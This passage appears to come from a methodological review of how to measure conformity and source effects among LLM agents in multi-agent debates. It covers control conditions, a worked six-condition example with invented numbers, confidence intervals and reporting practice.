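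Batra and colleagues varied a peer's status and track record separately, since a label such as "expert" combines the two. They described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and gave it a strong or a poor record on similar questions. They measured the effect in logits, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the peer's answer by about 2.7.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
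|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| From poor record to strong record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |

The record had the larger effect in all three models. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

An agent's own name on a response is also a source label. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels, presenting a peer's text as the agent's own latest opinion and the agent's text as the peer's, the models moved towards the text labelled as their own by 0.75 to 1.30 logits. This self-anchoring conflicts with Choi and colleagues' finding that labels in debates mostly made agents defer to their peers. The results may differ because Batra and colleagues read the model's preference before it wrote any reasoning, whereas Choi and colleagues recorded its answer afterwards.

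Hu and Qu attribute much of the no-speaker effect to repetition. But in one of their experiments, they varied the number of lines supporting the wrong answer in tests of two models, and the results suggest that a single line is enough.

| Number of lines | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unattributed line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Each line from a different named speaker | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

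Repeating the unattributed line made it less effective, perhaps because six identical lines look odd. Adding speakers helped at first, with three persuading the models more often than one, but a single unattributed line was more persuasive than any number of named speakers. A researcher who finds that models follow a large majority therefore can't assume that the number of speakers is the reason.

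These lines contain only an answer, while peers in a debate usually give reasons. In Batra and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its final answer moved the model by 1.31 logits, and the answer alone moved it by 0.59. A speaker-free control for an ordinary debate should therefore keep the peer's whole argument and remove only the signs that a peer wrote it, such as "I disagree with Agent 1".

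### Whether following an unattributed answer is conformity

Hu and Qu would attribute only the increase over the no-speaker rate to social influence, because an agent that follows "The answer is B" when nobody has said it isn't yielding to a group. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, they regard most of the effect as informational, meaning that the model treats the line as evidence. Calling this conformity would suggest that the model is sensitive to other agents, which it may not be.

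But in a real debate the line is there only because a peer wrote it. If conformity means moving to an answer because peers gave it, the move counts as conformity even if the agent would have followed the same words from any source. Someone who wants to know how easily a mistake spreads between agents should count the whole effect, because removing the speaker's name would do little to stop the spread.

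The subtraction can also give strange results. When the lines were attributed to six numbered people, models abandoned 57.4% of their right answers, 9.1 points less than when the same lines had no speaker. The labels apparently made the lines less convincing, and it would be odd to read the difference as negative social influence from the six people.

Even when the prompt names no speaker, the model may infer one. It may treat an unattributed line as a hint from whoever wrote the prompt and follow it out of deference to the user. Hu and Qu introduced the lines with "The following text appeared before your final answer", which could suggest that the model had written them. They use "speaker-free" to mean only that the prompt names no source, and they report that text presented as coming from outside, such as a web page, was at least as persuasive. This makes it unlikely that the model followed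 the lines because it took them for its own, but it could still have been deferring to the user.

The two comparisons are best given separate names: "conformity" for the difference between runs with and without the peer's answer, and "source effect" for the difference between the same text with and without a named speaker. An unmarked transcript removes most of the source effect. When Tang and colleagues hide the agents' identities, an agent can tell from the heading "Previous Discussion" that somebody gave each answer, but not who, so any influence the peer has in those runs must come almost entirely from what it wrote.

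## Choosing, checking and reporting a design

No single combination of restrictions and controls suits every test, so a designer should begin with the claim they want to support.

A researcher who wants to claim that peers change a model's answers needs a no-peer run that starts from the same first answers and gives the agent the same information about its own past. If the agents are identical and the transcript doesn't show who wrote each answer, the researcher should also choose the peer's answer in advance. Otherwise, symmetry fixes the shift rate regardless of what the model does.

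Testing whether a model keeps its answer because it can see it doesn't require peers. The researcher shows the agent its answer, hides it, or shows it under someone else's name, and counts how often the agent repeats it. The right measure here is obstinacy rather than the shift rate.

To claim that a label changes a model's deference, the researcher has to show the model the same text with and without the label, in random order both times. Batra and colleagues also varied the position of the response labelled as the agent's own. Moving it changed the models' preferences by at most about 0.03 logits, while changing the label shifted them by at least 0.75, so order can't explain their result.

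To test the claim that a deployed team converges too fast, the researcher should instead leave the team's memory and labels as they are, and compare the team with the same agents working alone for the same number of rounds. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose measures that need only the debate transcript. One measure counts convergence as premature if most of the total fall in the spread of opinions happens in a single round.

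The averages that Fadel and colleagues published show roughly how this measure behaves. In their fully connected groups, the largest fall in one round was about 51% of the total fall in standard deviation. For agents working alone it was about 104%, because their opinions narrowed sharply in the second round and then spread out slightly. By this measure, agents that never read a peer converged more prematurely than the connected groups did. The measure may still be useful, but only if the group's result is compared with that of a solo run.

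Convergence is also more worrying if agents make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues express this as the number of independent voters that three agents are worth:

```
effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)
```

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The result is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds without communication. So about half or more of the missing independence did not come from discussion.

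### The designs side by side

Researchers have limited what agents read in other ways too. The agents in *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) must agree on a name for something, and they remember only the last few names they heard from others, never their own choices. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent keeps its whole dialogue history and also sees its peers' latest responses. The prompts in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) list every earlier round, with "(YOU)" beside the agent's own entries. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with a noise control, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems.

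| Design | Removes | Leaves | Newly introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, own turns marked | Nothing | Every cause | Longer prompts each round |
| Own answer absent | Self-anchoring and the pull of seeing that answer | Re-derivation, the peer's answer and argument | A one-sided prompt, with only the peer's answer in it |
| Own answer unmarked | Most self-anchoring and most deference to a peer label | The pull of both answers, recognition by style, familiarity | A shift rate fixed by symmetry if the agents are identical |
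| Latest round only | Direct effects of earlier rounds, repeated arguments | Earlier influence restated in the latest responses | The loss of any argument that nobody repeats |
| Memory of others' answers only | Direct sight of the agent's own past answers | Repetition by peers | The agent's own answer coming back from peers who adopted it |
| Peer's answer chosen in advance | Symmetry, differences in what peers happen to say | Self-anchoring, re-derivation | Answers or arguments a real peer might never give |
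| No-peer control | The peer's answer and argument | Self-anchoring, re-derivation, random variation | A possible hint that the agent's answer is wrong |
| No-speaker control | The source label | The answer and argument | An implied speaker, such as the user |
| Noise control | Relevant content from peers | The presence of other text | Confusion caused by irrelevant text |

None of these designs removes re-derivation.

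### A six-condition experiment

The following example uses invented numbers. A model has answered A to each of several hundred four-option questions, and the experimenter has chosen B as the peer's answer. Fresh agents then receive each question again in six versions. The table gives the text added to the question in each version and how often the agents answer B.

| | Own answer absent | Own answer unmarked | Own answer marked |
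|---|---|---|---|
| Text added without a peer | None | "An earlier answer was A." | "You previously answered A." |
| Agents answering B | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Text added with a peer | "An earlier answer was B." | "Earlier answers were A and B." (random order) | "You previously answered A. Another agent answered B." |
| Agents answering B | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| Peer effect | 30 points | 28 points | 38 points |

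Each column gives the effect of the peer's answer for one level of memory. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 38-point figure comes closest to an ordinary debate, where the agent knows its own answer, while the 30-point figure applies to an agent without access to it.

The rows separate the effect of seeing A from the effect of knowing whose answer it was. Without a peer, adding an unmarked A lowers the rate of B from 20% to 12%, and marking it as the agent's own lowers the rate to 8%. With a peer, adding an unmarked A lowers the rate from 50% to 40%, but marking it raises the rate to 46%. Marking authorship therefore lowers the rate by 4 points without a peer and raises it by 6 with one, so the labels increase the peer's effect by 10 points, from 28 to 38. This increase is the net effect of two labels, because the marked version identifies B as another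 agent's answer as well as A as the agent's own.

Comparing cells from different columns gives misleading results. A researcher who ran the marked debate but used the question alone as a control would report a peer effect of 46 − 20 = 26 points, when the effect at that level of memory is 38. Seeing A lowered the debate rate by 10 points and the labels raised it by 6, so a researcher who compared only the debates with A absent (50%) and A marked (46%) might conclude that memory hardly matters.

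The experimenter should also record how often agents answer A, C and D. If the rate of B falls from 12% to 8%, the agents may be repeating A more often, which would be self-anchoring, or choosing C or D more often.

Hao and colleagues have data for the last column. In a second version of their experiment with 500 cases, GPT-4o saw an answer presented as its own, with or without a peer's wrong answer. It chose that wrong answer 63.6% of the time when the peer gave it and 8.2% of the time when nobody had mentioned it, a peer effect of about 55 percentage points. However, Hao and colleagues had picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway.

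### Matching the answers on display

The six prompts contain different numbers of answers. B is the only answer in the prompt when the agent's own answer is absent, but the unmarked version also shows A. The fall from 50% to 40% might come from seeing A in particular or from seeing any other answer alongside B. An extra condition that shows B next to C would separate the two effects. If 47% of agents chose B in that condition, 3 of the 10 percentage points would come from seeing another answer and 7 from that answer being A.

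Each prompt without a peer also has one fewer answer than the prompt below it. Neutral filler can at least match the length, but irrelevant text can have its own effects, so the plain no-peer version is worth keeping too.

Once several peers agree, adding more may make little difference. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* found that conformity was often similar with five and ten other participants, and in many cases was higher with five. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many peers each agent read and found high conformity even with two.

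How the answers are split matters much more. Hao and colleagues took GPT-4o agents that had started with a wrong answer, showed them the answers of four peers, and varied how many of those peers were right.

| Peers with the right answer | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ended up right | 5.6% | 14.0% | 61.2% | 89.2% |

Every prompt contained four peer answers, but increasing the number of correct ones from one to two raised accuracy by 47 points. Two conditions with the same number of peers are therefore comparable only if the same number of peers support each option.

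### Adding a history condition

The six-condition experiment takes 18,000 calls, with 300 questions and ten calls per question in each condition. A history condition also requires conversations that have lasted several rounds. Generating these with two agents answering 300 questions over three rounds would take another 1,800 calls.

The experimenter would save these conversations and give fresh agents one of three prompts: the latest round alone, all three rounds, or the latest round after an equally long discussion of a different question. The third prompt shows whether any change comes from the history or just from the longer text. Using the same saved conversations for all three keeps the latest round identical.

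These three conditions take 9,000 calls and measure whether history changes how often an agent adopts its peer's latest answer. Measuring whether history changes the peer's effect would also require a no-peer version of each condition. For these versions, the agent has to continue alone from the same Round 0 answer for two more rounds, because its later responses in the saved conversations may repeat what the peer said even if the peer's own responses are deleted. Generating those rounds takes 600 calls, and running the three no-peer conditions takes another 9,000.

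The whole experiment would need 18,000 + 1,800 + 9,000 + 600 + 9,000 = 38,400 calls, more than twice the original number. Computation would increase by more than the number of calls, because the prompts with history are longer. The experimenter would also have to start with more than 300 questions, because the experiment can only use conversations in which the agents still disagree.

A cheaper plan is to run the original six conditions first and add history only for the version closest to the system of interest.

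### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity near one half with identical agents | Symmetry between the agents | Choose the peer's answer in advance, or compare with answers given alone |
| Unmarked identical agents clearly favour one side | Fixed order, a memory leak or too few cases | Check the shuffling and search the saved prompts |
| More answers change in the control than with peers | An unstable model, or a request that implies a mistake | Count moves to the peer's answer and use "answer again" in both runs |
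| The shift rate falls from round to round | Easily swayed agents have already switched | Analyse the first exchange separately, or restart from saved transcripts |
| The result depends on the order of responses | A preference for the first or last response | Put each response in each position equally often |
| Very few disagreements | A model that nearly always repeats itself, or saved responses | Check that repeated calls are new, then use harder questions or another model |

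Hao and colleagues ran into the last problem with Llama-3-8B. They left the model out because, at temperature 0, its five agents disagreed on only 67 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and 3 of 198 GPQA questions.

Missing answers can also distort a comparison. In Batra and colleagues' debates, answers that the software couldn't read were most common in Round 0. Counting them as wrong would have made the initial vote look worse and the debate look better, so they compared accuracy only on questions where every agent gave a readable answer at both the start and the end. This makes the comparison fair but excludes questions on which agents had trouble with the format.

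Keeping only the confident changes of answer, to filter out random ones, would not isolate social influence. When models abandoned a right answer in Hu and Qu's experiments, they gave the new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, and many of those changes happened with no speaker in the prompt.

### Repeated calls and different questions

Each prompt needs several calls. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* uses 120 calls for each combination of condition and number of peers. If half of 120 answers follow the peers, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 percentage points either way. This interval covers only random variation in answers to that prompt, and the result could be quite different for another question.

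Repeated calls about one question are also worth less than the same number of calls about different questions, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. A common approximation is

```
effective calls = calls / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]
```

where m is the number of calls per question and ρ is now the correlation between answers to the same question. In the invented experiment, each condition has 3,000 calls, ten for each question. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545 independent calls. A rate near 50% would then have a margin of 4.2 points, not the 1.8 that 3,000 independent calls would give.

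The margin of error grows when the researcher subtracts one rate from another. If the researcher treats the conditions as independent, the margin is about 6 points for a peer effect and about 8 for the difference between two peer effects, so the 10-point effect of the labels would be only just distinguishable from zero. Because every question appears in every condition, the researcher can instead calculate the difference for each question and then average these differences, which usually makes the margin smaller.

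Batra and colleagues get their intervals by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the observations for each question drawn, and repeating this 2,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Hao and colleagues use the same method and report a strict-conformity rate of 29.3% on MMLU-Pro, with an interval from 27.5% to 31.2%. Treating all 3,277 cases as independent would give about 27.7% to 30.9%, so clustering by question made little difference there. It matters more when there are many calls per question.

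For long discussions, the unit of analysis should be at least the whole conversation. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network with three random seeds. All three runs ended in the same type of final state in only 8 of 36 combinations, so a single run per condition would have been unreliable. They resampled whole sets of runs that share a starting point, and warned that their intervals are probably still too narrow because these sets share simulated populations.

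### Stating which disagreements count

Shift rates are calculated from disagreements, which can be a small and unusual part of the data. GPT-4o agents disagreed on 21% of the MMLU-Pro questions that Hao and colleagues used, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents on only 3%, so the two models' conformity rates come from largely different questions. To compare groups of different sizes, Hao and colleagues used the 60 questions that had caused disagreement at every group size. Researchers can compare models the same way. They should also report the number of disagreements and any further selection, such as keeping only agents that started with a right answer.

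Prompt wording is another source of uncertainty that an interval usually leaves out. Tang and colleagues tested 22 prompt formats on ordinary fairness benchmarks. For a typical pair of model and question category, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variance in scores, depending on the measure. In MAC-Fairness they use one format throughout and argue that its effect cancels out when they subtract shift rates, but a format that makes a model rely more on its assigned identity would change the difference itself. Repeating the main comparison with a second wording is an easy check. When Hao and colleagues paraphrased their prompt, strict conformity on GPQA fell from 29.2% to 25.6%.

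### Is a restricted test realistic?

Tang and colleagues describe MAC-Fairness as testing models in "natural multi-agent conversation", and write that removing memory lets them vary identity alone while "preserving ecological validity", which is how well a result carries over to real settings. Holding everything else fixed gives an experimenter control, but often at the expense of realism. Deployed agents usually keep a memory and know which turns are their own. A conversation between two agents that can't tell who wrote what, and can read only the latest exchange, is unlike most deployed conversations, and in that sense not natural. A test of this kind measures one component of behaviour and can't by itself predict how a deployed team will behave.

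The component is still worth measuring. If the agents in a team give in to their peers too readily, the team's designers need to know whether to change the labels, the memory or the model, and it's hard to find out by watching the whole team. Some systems may also resemble the restricted test, such as one that sends two unsigned drafts to a fresh reviewer each time. Adding memory would make the test less realistic for these systems.

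The data in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggest that what agents take from one another depends only on the current prompt, whereas classical models of opinion assume an internal state that builds up over time. A deployed agent's memory is part of its current prompt, so this finding gives no reason to think that removing the memory would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

The effect of memory may also depend on who talks to whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had networks of 16 agents play a game in which pairs earned points by choosing the same letter. Each agent, run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, including its own choices. Over 432 runs, a longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones faster. The centralised networks settled sooner into a split, with different groups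 using different letters, rather than reaching agreement sooner.

This was a coordination game with no arguments, a reward for agreeing and no condition without memory, so it can't show what memory would do in a debate. But if the effect can change direction with the network, a researcher can't apply a standard correction for memory to the result of a stateless test.

The better course is to restore what the test removed, one step at a time. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) similarly advise organisations that use teams of agents to test in stages and look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. A researcher could start with the six conditions, add the full history, and then compare the deployed team with the same agents working alone. Suppose the peer effect is 38 points when agents see only their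 latest answer and 15 when they have the full history. The 15-point effect would be the better guide to a deployed team with that history, and the researcher would know that something in the history had reduced the effect by 23 points.

### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes such a test should give readers:

- the model version, the sampling settings and the dates of the calls
- the complete prompt for every condition, including system prompts, labels and the final request
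- what each agent could read: its own answer, the number and split of peer answers, and how many rounds
- how the software ordered the responses
- the number of questions, conversations and calls, and how many answers were missing or unreadable
- which cases count towards each rate, and how many disagreements there were in each round
- counts of own, peer and third answers in every condition, including the controls
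- how they calculated the intervals, and which comparison they had chosen in advance
- the saved transcripts, or at least a random sample of them
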